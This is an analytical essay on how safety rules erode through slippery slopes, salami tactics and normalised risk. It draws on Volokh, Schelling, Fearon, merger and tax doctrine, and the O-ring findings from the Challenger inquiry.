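The first step may also change people's opinion of the next. Most of us can't research every hazard, so we treat the law as evidence. Volokh's example is peyote, a hallucinogenic drug. Someone who knows nothing about it may assume that Congress consulted experts before banning it, and conclude that it is probably dangerous. He calls this the is-ought heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people infer what ought to be from what is.

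Loosening a rule once can make people more willing to loosen it again, because the first change can suggest that the hazard is less serious. If an agency doubles the amount of a chemical that workers may breathe in, a reader of the new rule may reasonably infer that the chemical is less harmful than people thought, and so be less worried by a proposal to double the limit again. Her inference is sound if the agency acted on new evidence about the chemical. If it acted because the old limit was expensive, her inference is mistaken, even though the agency's decision may have been defensible.

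Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where people have no firm views, judge by practical results more than by principle, trust the institution and find the subject complicated. He says these conjectures are unproven, but they fit technical safety rules fairly well, since few people have settled opinions about filter standards. Officials can be influenced too, because an agency in one country often looks at what an agency in another has allowed.

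People also forget the reasons behind a decision. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that police didn't need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. One reason was that callers know the telephone company keeps such records, because their bills list long-distance calls. Twenty-two years later, Congress debated whether police could track the email addresses and web pages a person used. Both sides largely took the telephone decision for granted, and nobody mentioned the point about bills, which didn't apply to the internet. Similarly, an agency might allow one laboratory to do without an airlock because its strain of the virus doesn't spread through air. A later applicant with another strain could cite the decision as proof that laboratories don't need airlocks.

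An amendment also changes which proposals look extreme. Volokh cites an experiment in which people chose between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, and half picked the mid-priced one. When the experimenters added an expensive model, people favoured the mid-priced camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. While the virus ban is in force, open work is the most extreme option. After a few years of licensing, hardly anyone talks about the ban, and if somebody proposes abolishing building standards as well, open work becomes the moderate choice.

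People may credit the first amendment with improvements it didn't cause. If better brakes reduce accidents after a speed limit is raised, councillors may think the higher limit was safe, or even that it helped. Volokh suggests agreeing on how to measure the results before the first amendment passes, when opponents of the next one have more bargaining power. This agreement is of little help when the risk is a catastrophe too rare to measure.

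### Steps too small to argue about

In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh argues that a series of small changes can succeed without persuading anyone, because people have limited time and spend it on big proposals. On small ones, they defer to the institutions they usually trust. Journalists also lose interest, and he says few would want to cover the sixth or seventh step in a series.

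Suppose an agency proposes letting a chemical plant test its pressure valves every 13 months instead of every 12. The plant's managers and a few officials will read the proposal. A resident who objects to one extra month will look petty, and most people don't want to seem petty or extreme. If the interval grows by a month each year until it reaches 24 months, there may never be a meeting when objecting feels reasonable.

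A series of small changes sometimes meets more resistance than one large change. Volokh observes that if some people fight every tax increase, however small, a government might find it easier to raise a rate from 20 to 40 percent all at once than in ten steps. The same could be true of a safety rule that a residents' group or trade union watches closely. So the danger of gradual loosening is greatest for obscure rules, where nobody is tracking the changes.

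### Stronger friends of the next step

An amendment can create a group that will campaign for the next one. If a legislature allows marijuana sales but bans advertising, Volokh expects the new industry to grow and then lobby against the advertising ban. Its employees will vote, and legislators from states that grow marijuana will listen to it. Licensing the virus would likewise create laboratories with staff to pay and an inspectorate whose budget grows with the number of laboratories.

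The balance of votes can shift even if no individual changes their mind. Volokh imagines that half of all voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half support it by 75 to 25. The ban would lose, with 52.5 percent against. Then a law that makes guns harder to buy gradually reduces gun owners to 40 percent of voters. Each group still splits as before, but 53 percent of voters now favour the ban.

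A new industry does not always want looser rules. The few licensed laboratories might prefer to keep licences scarce, because open work would let in competitors. They could become the strongest defenders of licensing against both the ban and open work. In that case, the first amendment would have made the second less likely.

Legislators also judge a lobby's strength by its recent victories, because they don't know how many votes they would lose by opposing it. When New York repealed its state prohibition law in 1923, opponents of the national ban on alcohol got a great psychological lift, according to a history of Prohibition that Volokh quotes. Similarly, if a haulage association gets the village speed limit raised to 55, councillors elsewhere may conclude that residents' groups are weak. This political momentum depends on how strong the association looks, whereas the marijuana industry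 in Volokh's example actually becomes stronger.

People can easily invent a story of this kind for almost any pair of laws, but Volokh is fairly strict about his own. He lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation, and finds only the two that lower the cost of confiscation fairly plausible. His list is therefore more useful for checking whether a particular rule might lead to another than for predicting that rules generally will.

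### The voters who can stop halfway

Volokh expects few slippery slopes among rational, well-informed voters, but this also requires their preferences to be single-peaked. Suppose 30 percent want no cameras, 40 percent want plain cameras and 30 percent want the full system. The 40 percent vote with those who want the full system to install cameras, then with those who want no cameras to block the full system. They can stop at plain cameras because the other two groups each prefer plain cameras to the opposite extreme.

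This reasoning also requires that preferences stay the same between votes. In the virus example, everyone's preferences are single-peaked at every vote, but the rule still loosens because ten years of licensing made open work the new favourite of 20 percent of voters. So a survey that found single-peaked preferences before the first amendment would be only partly reassuring. Researchers would also have to ask people whether their preferences would change once the laboratories existed.

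An expert agency may seem closer to Volokh's ideal than the public is, since its staff have time and information. That should protect it from some of these mechanisms, particularly inattention to small changes. Expertise offers less protection against falling costs or a growing industry, which change the facts a well-informed official would consider.

### Words with blurred edges

Many safety rules rely on words such as "low-risk", "adequate" or "reasonable precautions". Rizzo and Whitman show how a series of honest officials can stretch such a word until it covers almost anything. They place every case on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for some action and 0 the clearest case against it. Officials consider two cases similar if they are less than 0.1 apart, and they follow precedent by deciding similar cases the same way.

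A chain of "similar" cases, like a chain of "not much worse" ones, can end far from where it started. Suppose a lab exempts an experiment from a safety check because it is low-risk. The experiment has a safety score of 0.95, so the exemption is right. The next experiment is similar, at 0.90, and the one after that is at 0.85. If each new case scores 0.05 lower than the last, the 17th after the original exemption scores 0.10, where an exemption is plainly wrong.

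Whether following precedent loosens a rule depends on where the series begins. If the first application had been at 0.05 and the agency had refused it, a chain of similar refusals could have denied exemptions to experiments that deserved them. Officials repeat whatever kind of decision they treat as the precedent, so an agency can reduce the danger by stating that the general rule counts as a precedent and exemptions don't.

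Sympathy gives officials another reason to stretch a rule. Rizzo and Whitman imagine judges who would like to make exceptions for deserving people but also want a reputation for following precedent. Only a very compassionate judge makes the first exception. After that, each exception makes the next look less like a departure from precedent, so less compassionate judges make them too. Most of the judges may think the system has become too lenient, yet each still prefers to be kind in the case before them. An official deciding on an application from a children's hospital is in a similar position.

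### The answer that a line can be drawn later

Sceptics reply that people can always stop when they reach a bad case. In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer calls that future bad case the "danger case". By his definition, which Rizzo and Whitman quote, someone who makes a slippery slope argument already admits that the present case looks harmless and differs in words from the danger case. A sceptic who only points out the difference therefore hasn't answered the argument.

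Volokh says philosophers have mostly studied theoretical questions about slippery slope arguments, such as whether they are logically valid, and he cites Eric Lode's *Slippery Slope Arguments and Legal Reasoning* (1999) as a guide to that work. Neither Schauer nor Volokh needs to claim that A must lead to B, which is usually false as a matter of logic.

Rizzo and Whitman answer the sceptics by pointing out that the people who accept the first step may not be the ones who decide on the next, and that the later decision-makers may face different costs. For example, a government that begins to pay for everyone's medical treatment has a new reason to regulate what people eat. It could still choose not to, but that would now cost it more. Schauer, as quoted by Volokh, adds that people may distrust even their own later judgment, as smokers do when they keep no cigarettes in the house while trying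 to quit.

A better objection is that if later people want the change, the present generation has no right to call it bad. Rizzo and Whitman reply that today's decision helps create the circumstances in which the later one looks attractive, and that people are entitled to care about those circumstances. They concede that this judges the future by present values. The objection is strong for ordinary rules, since the 55 percent who choose open work may be right, but it is weaker if the mistake could be one that nobody recovers from.

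*Living on a Slippery Slope* objects that causal slippery slope arguments persuade people even when the details are vague, and that a better argument can always replace a sound one. The vagueness is a real fault, but it is fairly easy to fix by explaining how one step leads to the next. A legislator learns very little from "this is a slippery slope," but she can see what to amend if she hears that the law lets the agency add laboratories without a vote and that the agency's fees rise with every laboratory.

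### Good changes that fail because people fear the next one

Suppose that before the vote on licensing, the 25 percent who like it best read about slippery slopes and realise that licensing may lead to open work, which they currently like less than the ban. If they all vote against licensing, it loses by 65 to 35, although 60 percent of voters prefer it to the ban on its own merits. Volokh concedes that fear of the slope can do this harm, which he calls the slippery slope inefficiency.

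His remedy is a firm limit on larger, later changes. A constitutional right to own guns that still permitted some regulation would make confiscation much less likely, so some gun owners could accept registration without fearing worse. A limit on large changes can therefore make moderate ones easier. For the virus, the country could require a two-thirds majority to allow open work but leave licensing to an ordinary vote. A proposal for open work ten years later would then fail with 55 percent of the vote, so supporters of licensing could safely vote for it now. If the two-thirds requirement applied to every change, licensing would fail with 60 percent.

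Volokh gives the US Constitution as an example of limits that partly worked. Its checks and balances, and later the Bill of Rights, reassured people who feared that a small federal government would grow into a powerful one. He thinks this has largely happened anyway, though probably more slowly than it would have without those limits. Rizzo and Whitman explain why limits wear away. An arbitrary cutoff stops arguments about individual cases, but someone can still ask why it is 70 and not 69, and the cutoff can then move one step at a time.

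Volokh also suggests smaller remedies. A government can deliberately make the next step expensive, for instance by buying cameras that don't work with face recognition. Legislators can also combine a loosening that one side wants with a tightening that the other wants, so that neither side appears to have won. A council might raise the village speed limit and approve a crossing in the same vote.

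People who can't get such guarantees may adopt cruder defences. One is to oppose even small changes unless they bring great benefits. Another, which Volokh calls the ad hominem heuristic, is to oppose modest proposals from any group known to want a drastic one. He thinks this is often rational, though bad-mannered. Both defences would also block amendments that make people safer. Refusing an amendment can even bring about the feared result, because the public may abolish a rule it finds absurdly rigid.

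### Telling a slope from a change that people wanted anyway

Volokh wants more historical research on which laws came about through slippery slopes. He quotes a case from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993, the vice chairwoman of the regional health commission said there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places, because the commission was concerned with children's access to cigarette machines. In 2000, the commission banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The later ban doesn't prove her wrong, because opinion about smoking may have hardened in those seven years whatever the commission had done about the machines.

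To judge whether one amendment made the next more likely, investigators need to know what changed between the two decisions, since the order of events isn't enough to show this. Each way one amendment can lead to another should produce different evidence.

| Suspected mechanism | Traces to look for |
|---|---|
| Lower costs | The estimated cost of the next step fell after the first, and people who had objected to the cost changed sides |
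| An unpopular halfway rule | People who opposed the first amendment voted for the second |
| Changed attitudes | Opinion moved after the amendment, and supporters of the next step cited it as evidence of safety |
| Inattention to small steps | Few people took part in each decision, and a majority opposes the total when someone asks |
| Political power | Much of the campaign for the next step came from groups that the first one created or enlarged |
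| Political momentum | Legislators changed sides soon after a victory, although costs and opinion had not moved |

Investigators should also check whether support for the final step was already growing before the first amendment. If it was, and it kept growing at the same rate, the amendment probably had little effect. Asking people whether they like the result doesn't show whether the amendment caused it. In the virus example, 55 percent of voters like the result, but licensing still caused it.

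Comparing places gives stronger evidence. Suppose 40 similar towns vote on a small first increase in a speed limit, and it passes by a vote or two in 20 of them and fails by a vote or two in the other 20. The two groups should be much alike, because luck decided most of the votes. If the towns that passed the increase later reach 80 km/h far more often, the first increase probably helped cause the later ones. Towns that passed it and then stopped at 55 km/h are just as informative, and Volokh suggests studying cases where further loosening seemed likely but never happened.

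This kind of comparison is seldom possible for rules against catastrophe. A class of weapons may have only one treaty, and no one can observe what would have happened if governments had refused its first amendment. Investigators must then rely on the traces a mechanism leaves, which can show that it was at work but are much weaker evidence of how much difference it made.

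## What if someone cuts the slices on purpose?

A haulage association that wants a speed limit of 80 km/h but first asks for 55 is using salami tactics. Most research on the tactic is about governments taking land or influence from rivals, but much of the reasoning also applies to rules.

### A phrase from Budapest

Mátyás Rákosi led the Hungarian Communist Party after the Second World War. In the free elections of 1945 his party won 17 percent of the vote, against 56.5 percent for the democratic Smallholders Party, yet within a few years it controlled the country. Time's *Hungary* reported Rákosi's explanation in 1952. He had joined a coalition, kept his opponents divided and demanded a little more each day, "like cutting up a salami, thin slice after thin slice". For example, the party at first requested only state control of the banks.

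The evidence that Rákosi coined the phrase "salami tactics" is weak, though writers often credit him with it. In a passage quoted in *Salami and Reparations*, he says "In those days this was called 'salami tactics'", as if other people already used the term. The historian Norman Stone suggested that one of Rákosi's opponents, Zoltán Pfeiffer, may have invented it.

The events were probably messier than the phrase implies. Mazower writes in *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?* (1998) that the Communist takeovers across eastern Europe looked similar "in retrospect". The editor who introduces the extract takes him to mean that commentators later imposed the idea of salami tactics on muddled and opportunistic events. Rákosi himself acknowledged the help of the occupying Soviet army. And according to Time, he refused to take the Interior Ministry, which ran the secret police, in slices. His party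 held all of it from the first day, which must have made it much more dangerous to resist him on everything else.

### The child at the water's edge

The best-known analysis of this tactic is in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling imagines a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in. If his parents accept that, he stands up, since this puts no more of him in the water. Then he wades about at the same depth, then a little deeper, and before long his parents are asking him not to swim out of sight.

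The child succeeds because it isn't clear what counts as being in the water. Schelling thinks most commitments, even carefully drafted ones, are unclear in this way. A government wouldn't start a war because a few drunken soldiers had wandered over its border, so it will let some intrusions pass, and usually nobody knows how large an intrusion it will tolerate. A rival can find out by probing. He stops a convoy or flies over a border, and if he meets resistance, he says it was an accident. If nobody objects, he does it again on a larger scale and treats the earlier incident as a precedent.

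Schelling also describes how the tactic can fail. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba little by little until, in 1962, the United States refused to accept any more. Neither side may know the limit beforehand, and this uncertainty can deter the person cutting the slices. A defender is harder to probe if she is known to react sometimes when she doesn't need to. Schelling compares this to placing an occasional booby trap at random.

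### Ten slices of ten

Suppose a defender values something at 100 and loses 15 whenever she responds to an attempt to take it. If someone tried to take all of it, she would respond, losing 15 to keep 100. So the taker divides it into ten slices worth 10 each. When he takes a slice, she lets it go, because responding would mean losing 15 to save 10. The same is true of every slice, so she loses all 100.

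If one response would end the whole series, she was wrong to let the first slice go. Responding then would have lost her 15 and saved all ten slices. If she lets one slice go and responds to the next, she loses 10 + 15 = 25, and if she lets two go, she loses 35. So she should respond immediately, even though the first slice is worth less than the response. A taker who expects her to do this has no reason to start. The tactic therefore works only if something makes this reasoning fail.

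Perhaps she doesn't know whether more slices are coming. Suppose she thinks each time that the taker has a 30 percent chance of coming back. If she concedes, she loses 10 now, 3 on average from the next slice, 0.9 from the one after that, and so on, or about 14.3 in total. This is less than the 15 she would lose by responding, so she concedes. If the chance were more than one in three, she would do better to respond. Conceding makes sense if her 30 percent estimate is right, but after four or five slices she should stop believing it. The taker has to keep the defender in doubt, perhaps by giving a different reason each time or by dealing with a new defender who never saw the earlier slices.

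The reasoning also fails if a response saves only the current slice. Responding to all ten then costs 150, more than the whole is worth, so even a defender with perfect foresight lets everything go. She would be better off if she could commit to responding every time. A taker who knew that every attempt would fail wouldn't try, and she would never have to respond. But that commitment is hard to believe, because when an attempt came she would have to spend 15 to save 10.

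The defender loses less with Schelling's random booby trap. Suppose that a response does end the series, but she can't tell a series from a harmless single request. She could respond to one slice in five, chosen at random. She would lose an average of 3 per slice, and the chance that all ten slices got through would be only about 11 percent. An authority could similarly pick one small application in five at random for a full investigation.

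### Slices thin enough for a defender who sees them coming

Foresight protects the defender less if the taker can cut thinner slices. Suppose he takes a slice worth 1 each year, responding would mean a loss of 15 for her, and she counts a loss next year as 10 percent smaller than the same loss now. Waiting a year reduces the loss from responding by 1.5, but she loses a slice worth 1. So she waits, and next year she faces the same choice. She knows that she will have lost everything in a hundred years, but with that discount, all those slices together are worth only about 10 to her today, less than the 15 she would lose by responding.

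*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) presents a mathematical model of two states dividing territory. In each period, one state takes what it wants, and the other either accepts the new division or starts a war that eliminates one of them. Both know that losing land weakens a state's army in later periods. Even so, the defender in the model usually gives way in a long series of small concessions, because the taker always demands the most the defender will give up without fighting.

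In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. Suppose a war would be as bad for the defender as losing the use of all the land for a year, and the defender discounts the future by 10 percent a year. It then gives up 1 percent of the territory every year until it has none. If land had no effect on military strength, the defender would give up 10 percent in the first year and nothing after that. So the defender resists harder when each loss weakens it, but it eventually loses everything.

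The demands can also stop partway. Suppose ten more points of territory add only five points to the chance of winning, and each state starts with half the land. The taker's share then levels off at 70 percent. At that point the defender holds 30 percent of the land but would have a 40 percent chance of winning a war, and the cost of war cancels out the difference. If ten points of territory add more than ten points to the chance of winning, a state that starts well ahead gradually takes nearly everything.

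In Fearon's model, a defender who cares enough about the future will refuse to concede if there is a smallest possible slice, however small. It may also fight over a small piece that would give the taker a sudden jump in power, such as the far bank of a river. The taker might want to promise not to use that advantage, but it can't bind itself, so the defender has no reason to believe it. Powell (2006) sees the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and in the 1938 crisis over Czechoslovakia.

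Hungary's Interior Ministry was a piece of this kind. In rule-making, the equivalent is an amendment that changes who decides on later ones, such as one that lets the roads department set speed limits. Fearon mentions a similar case, in which parties bargain over an electoral system that will determine their strength in later negotiations. An authority should resist such an amendment even if it adds no risk by itself.

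The discount rate matters most for rules meant to prevent catastrophe. Ten percent a year is high for a society that wants to survive for centuries, but it may be realistic for an official who would face an unpleasant fight now and will leave in a few years.

### How often governments do it

The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016 (*Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*, The National Interest, 2018). A fait accompli is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, which the other must then accept or try to undo. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) cites Altman's finding that states have been roughly nine times as likely to gain territory this way as by making threats.

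Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, also found that states have changed how they seize land. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. States now more often seize a small area and then try to avoid war, and they increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Large conquests have become less common while small seizures have persisted, according to the description of his latest book in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

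These findings show that governments often take a little and leave the other side to decide whether to fight, but not how many of the seizures were slices of a larger plan. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the causes of seizures often lie in military careers, and that people more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it". A series of small seizures could then look like a strategy even if nobody had one. So could a series of amendments proposed by managers who each wanted an achievement to their name.

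Maass thinks the tactic needs only broad ambitions and a readiness to use each success, not a complete plan. His examples are the American annexation of Florida in the early nineteenth century and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine. A few months after his article appeared, Russia invaded Ukraine on a much larger scale. Western governments had responded to the seizure of Crimea in 2014 mainly with sanctions, but this time they sent large quantities of weapons. The size of the attack probably explains much of the difference, although these governments had also already seen the earlier slices.

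### One large amendment cut into ten

Maass uses a model to identify five conditions that make the tactic attractive, and all of them can hold for a company that wants to loosen a safety rule. Suppose a chemical company wants to run a plant at 30 percent above its permitted pressure and asks for ten separate increases, each equal to 3 percent of the original limit.

- Responding is costly, because a regulator who refuses has to write a reasoned decision and may have to defend it on appeal.
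- Reversal is unlikely, because after each rise the company signs contracts that depend on the higher output.
- Each step is cheap, since the company can reuse most of the last application.
- The company can calm fears about later steps by presenting each rise as a final adjustment.
- Further gains are possible, because each approval serves as a precedent for the next application.

The company also benefits from the public's tolerance of small changes. But unlike a state seizing land, it has to ask first, so the regulator can refuse before anything changes. A state that has lost territory must start a confrontation to get it back. The regulator loses this advantage if the law treats an unanswered application as approved, or lets the company raise the pressure first and apply afterwards. The advantage also shrinks if the regulator has to prove that each small rise is dangerous.

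A refusal usually stops only the current slice, since the company can apply again next year. The regulator is like the defender who would have to pay 150 to save 100. Lawmakers could make a refusal last ten years unless the company brings new evidence. They could also charge the company for a full review, so that responding to a slice costs the regulator less than the slice is worth.

A series of small requests isn't always a trick. An engineer who raises the pressure by 3 percent and measures the effects for a year before asking for more is being careful, and her applications might look the same as the company's. A rule against splitting therefore has to depend either on the applicant's intent or on the combined effect of the requests.

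### Does a rule against splitting need proof of intent?

Under the step transaction doctrine, American courts can treat a series of formally separate steps as one transaction for tax purposes. They apply the doctrine through three tests.

Under the binding commitment test, the steps count as one if the taxpayer was already legally bound to take the later steps when she took the first. This requires a contract, whatever her motive, so she can avoid the test by not signing anything about the later steps. Under the mutual interdependence test, the steps count as one if the earlier ones would have been pointless without the later ones. A judge can usually decide this from the facts alone.

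Intention matters under the end result test, which joins steps if they were planned from the start to reach a particular result. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), a family had exchanged its McDonald's restaurants for shares in the company and sold most of the shares less than a year later. The US Tax Court treated the exchange and the sale as separate because it found that, when the family received the shares, it meant to keep them. Even under this test, steps can be joined when the taxpayer planned the result but did not intend to avoid tax.

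The European Union has a rule on splitting projects that doesn't depend on intention. EU law requires governments to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, and lets them set thresholds for some types of project. Ireland had set size thresholds for peat extraction, forestry and land reclamation. In *Commission v Ireland* (case C-392/96), the European Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that Ireland had exceeded its discretion. Its thresholds ignored the nature and location of projects, and it had not ensured that developers couldn't defeat the law's purpose by splitting projects.

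Suppose the assessment threshold for peat extraction is 50 hectares, and five companies each dig up 40 hectares of the same bog. None of them needs an assessment, although together they destroy 200 hectares. The Court's reasoning applies whether one developer set up all five companies or they are unrelated. The case was about Ireland's legislation, so the Court didn't have to examine any developer's motives.

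American merger law also looks at effects. Fisher's *Progression and Retrogression in Antitrust Scrutiny under the Merger Guidelines* explains that Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". But a company that buys small clinics one at a time may never make a purchase that has much effect on competition. If each clinic has 2 percent of a city's patients, the company has half of them after 25 purchases.

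The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, which share responsibility for reviewing mergers, address series of acquisitions in Guideline 8 of their 2023 Merger Guidelines. According to The National Law Review, the agencies may examine a buyer's past and concurrent purchases as well as its plans for future ones. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) adds that they may use the buyer's earlier acquisitions to assess whether a particular deal is legal. Evidence of a strategy helps the agencies, but the legal test is still the deal's effect. In the text reproduced in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Redline 2023 Draft Merger Guidelines*, the agencies also quote a description of the law's purpose as stopping "incipient threats to competition", which supports acting before the last purchase.

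An all-Democratic FTC adopted the Guidelines, but they survived a change of government. Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines* reports that the next chairman, Andrew Ferguson, kept them for the sake of stability, and the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief agreed. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes them as still shaping the agencies' reviews, with more focus on serial acquisitions. But they don't bind courts, and the agencies may not use them much. *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (Snyder, 2026), a draft by a Yale economist, notes that the Guidelines gave the agencies a way to challenge serial acquisitions, but its subtitle describes the outcome in high-tech enforcement as "A Null Result".

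The differences matter if someone applies these tests to the six votes that raised the village speed limit from 50 to 80.

| Test | What someone would have to show | Would it join the six votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | The later steps were already a legal duty | No, because the council was free to vote no each time |
| Mutual interdependence | The early steps were pointless without the later ones | No, because drivers gain from 55 even if the limit never rises again |
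| End result | Someone planned the result from the start | Only with evidence of a plan, such as a memo from the haulage association |
| *Commission v Ireland* | The pieces together may have a significant effect | Yes, whoever proposed them |
| Guideline 8 | The series as a whole may do the harm that the law prohibits | Yes, and it could also cover rises that the association still plans to request |

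The mutual interdependence test works badly for safety rules because a loosening amendment nearly always benefits someone immediately. The end result test would miss slippery slopes and drift, where nobody has a plan. Even when there is a plan, it may be the haulage association's, and the councillors who vote for each rise may know nothing about it. A test based on effects avoids these problems, but it also covers the careful engineer who raises the pressure in stages.

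How unfair this is to her depends on the consequences. In the Irish case, a developer caught by a proper threshold would have had to carry out an assessment, which takes time and money but doesn't stop a sound project. A test based on effects is therefore reasonable if it leads only to a closer look. Punishment should require more than proof of effects. American law makes it a crime to break up cash deposits to avoid the report that banks must file on deposits of more than $10,000, and the prosecutor has to prove that this was the purpose.

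A reviewer doesn't need evidence of a plan to open a review, but such evidence is still useful. If the council sees a memo in which the haulage association plans to reach 80 in steps, it should raise its estimate of the chance of another request from 30 percent to nearly 100 percent, and treat the request for 55 as a request for 80.

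## Why do the people in charge not notice the margin shrinking?

A safety margin can also shrink when everyone involved wants the rule to work. A well-documented example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, which killed all seven people on board. A presidential commission then published what engineers had found after each earlier flight and what managers at NASA, the American space agency, had decided to do about it.

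### Rings that were not supposed to burn

Each shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters. A booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint kept the burning gas inside. The secondary ring was there to seal the joint if the primary ring failed, and a layer of putty protected both from the heat. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in *An Accident Rooted in History* that neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the acceptable level of damage was originally zero.

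Some engineers had doubts before the first flight. In 1977, Thiokol filled a booster case with water under pressure and found that the joint opened slightly, although the company's engineers had calculated it would close. In January 1978, engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters, wrote that a proper seal was "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". A year later they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo.

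### How each finding became acceptable

Before every launch, managers held a series of meetings called flight readiness reviews, ending with one at NASA headquarters. NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after each flight, so engineers could inspect the rings and report the damage to the next review. The table gives the main findings recorded in *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Early flights had numbers, and later ones had codes such as 41-B.

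| Flight | Deepest erosion of a ring, in thousandths of an inch | How managers treated it in later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 53 | Not mentioned at the next review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 40 | "Acceptable" |
| 41-D, August 1984 | 46, with the first soot behind a primary ring | "Allowable" |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 38, with gas past several primary rings and heat on a secondary ring | "Acceptable risk" |
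| 51-D, April 1985 | 68 | Never mentioned |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 171, with a secondary ring also eroded | "Closed" |
| 51-I, August 1985 | 64 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | 39 | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

The word "acceptable" first appeared in March 1984, after flight 41-B. Thiokol had calculated that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 90 thousandths of an inch, and in a test a ring with a cut 95 thousandths deep had still sealed. That left a margin of about 5 percent. Thiokol worked out this limit only after rings had started to burn.

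On flight 51-B, a primary ring then eroded by 171 thousandths of an inch, almost twice the supposed maximum of 90. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the maximum applied only if the primary ring sealed, and this one never had. He told the next headquarters review that the problem was closed because technicians would test later joints at a higher pressure.

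After that, managers mostly compared new damage with old damage. The "within experience base" standard can only get looser, because the worst damage so far can never decrease. After 171, an erosion of 75 looked ordinary, although it was more than the 70 that Thiokol's analysts had by then calculated as the maximum. One commissioner suggested to Mulloy that NASA had loosened its criteria for flying as the damage got worse. Mulloy agreed, at least for the case in which the primary ring had not sealed.

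Even the test for faulty seals added to the damage. Technicians checked each joint by pumping air between its two rings, and they raised the pressure twice because the putty could hide a faulty ring at low pressure. But the air blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. At the joint next to the nozzle, the share of flights with damage or leaks rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after the first increase in pressure, and to 88 percent after the second. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the Presidential Commission that they knew about the connection. They accepted more damage so that they could confirm each primary ring could seal, which was defensible if the damage was harmless.

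After flight 51-B, Mulloy also imposed a launch constraint, which meant the problem had to be solved or explained before the next flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and senior managers above Marshall apparently didn't know it existed. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problem reports that had long been open. A Thiokol engineer recommended closing this one, though his team was still looking for a solution. When the chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake.

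### A backup that managers went on counting

In 1980, NASA listed the booster joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle but which had a backup, the secondary ring. After tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened, and that December they removed the word "redundant" from the classification. NASA required such parts to have a backup. In March 1983, a week before the next shuttle launch, managers approved a waiver, which is formal permission to fly without meeting a requirement.

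Many of the same people still believed that the secondary ring would nearly always work. In February 1985, the headquarters review accepted the damage from flight 51-C partly because of "redundancy", more than two years after NASA had officially stopped claiming it. The reviewer in the laboratory example made the same mistake when she assumed that the good filter was still in place. People who assume that a secondary safeguard works can tolerate a lot of damage to the primary one without feeling that they are taking a risk.

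Flight 51-C had also been the coldest so far, with the rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 Celsius). Thiokol reported that cold made leaks more likely. Marshall's managers had an 18-page analysis that covered this, but headquarters received one page that didn't mention temperature. Later in 1985, Thiokol squeezed rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100 degrees the rings stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 they lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 they had not regained contact after ten minutes.

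The night before Challenger's launch, managers saw no link between temperature and damage to the booster joints because they looked only at flights that had come back with damage. Across all earlier flights, the joints had been damaged on all 4 at 63°F or below but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above, and Challenger launched with its O-rings at 31°F.

According to *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, another chapter of the report, Thiokol first recommended against launching below 53 degrees, but the company's managers then overruled their engineers. Fifty-three degrees was the coldest temperature of any earlier flight, so even the people arguing for caution based their limit on past flights.

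### A "safety factor of three"

Managers also justified flying by claiming a safety factor of three. The erosion on 51-C had gone only a third of the way to the centre of the ring, and in an experiment a ring had failed when it was cut all the way to the centre.

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix he wrote as a member of the Commission, called this a strange use of the term "safety factor". Engineers who want a bridge to carry a certain load may design it to carry three times that load, to cover unexpected weights or flaws in the steel. If the ordinary load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because its designers didn't expect any crack and don't know what will make it grow. Erosion was likewise a sign that the engineers had misunderstood the joint.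 The measurements behind Thiokol's erosion formula were also scattered, and some were twice what it predicted.

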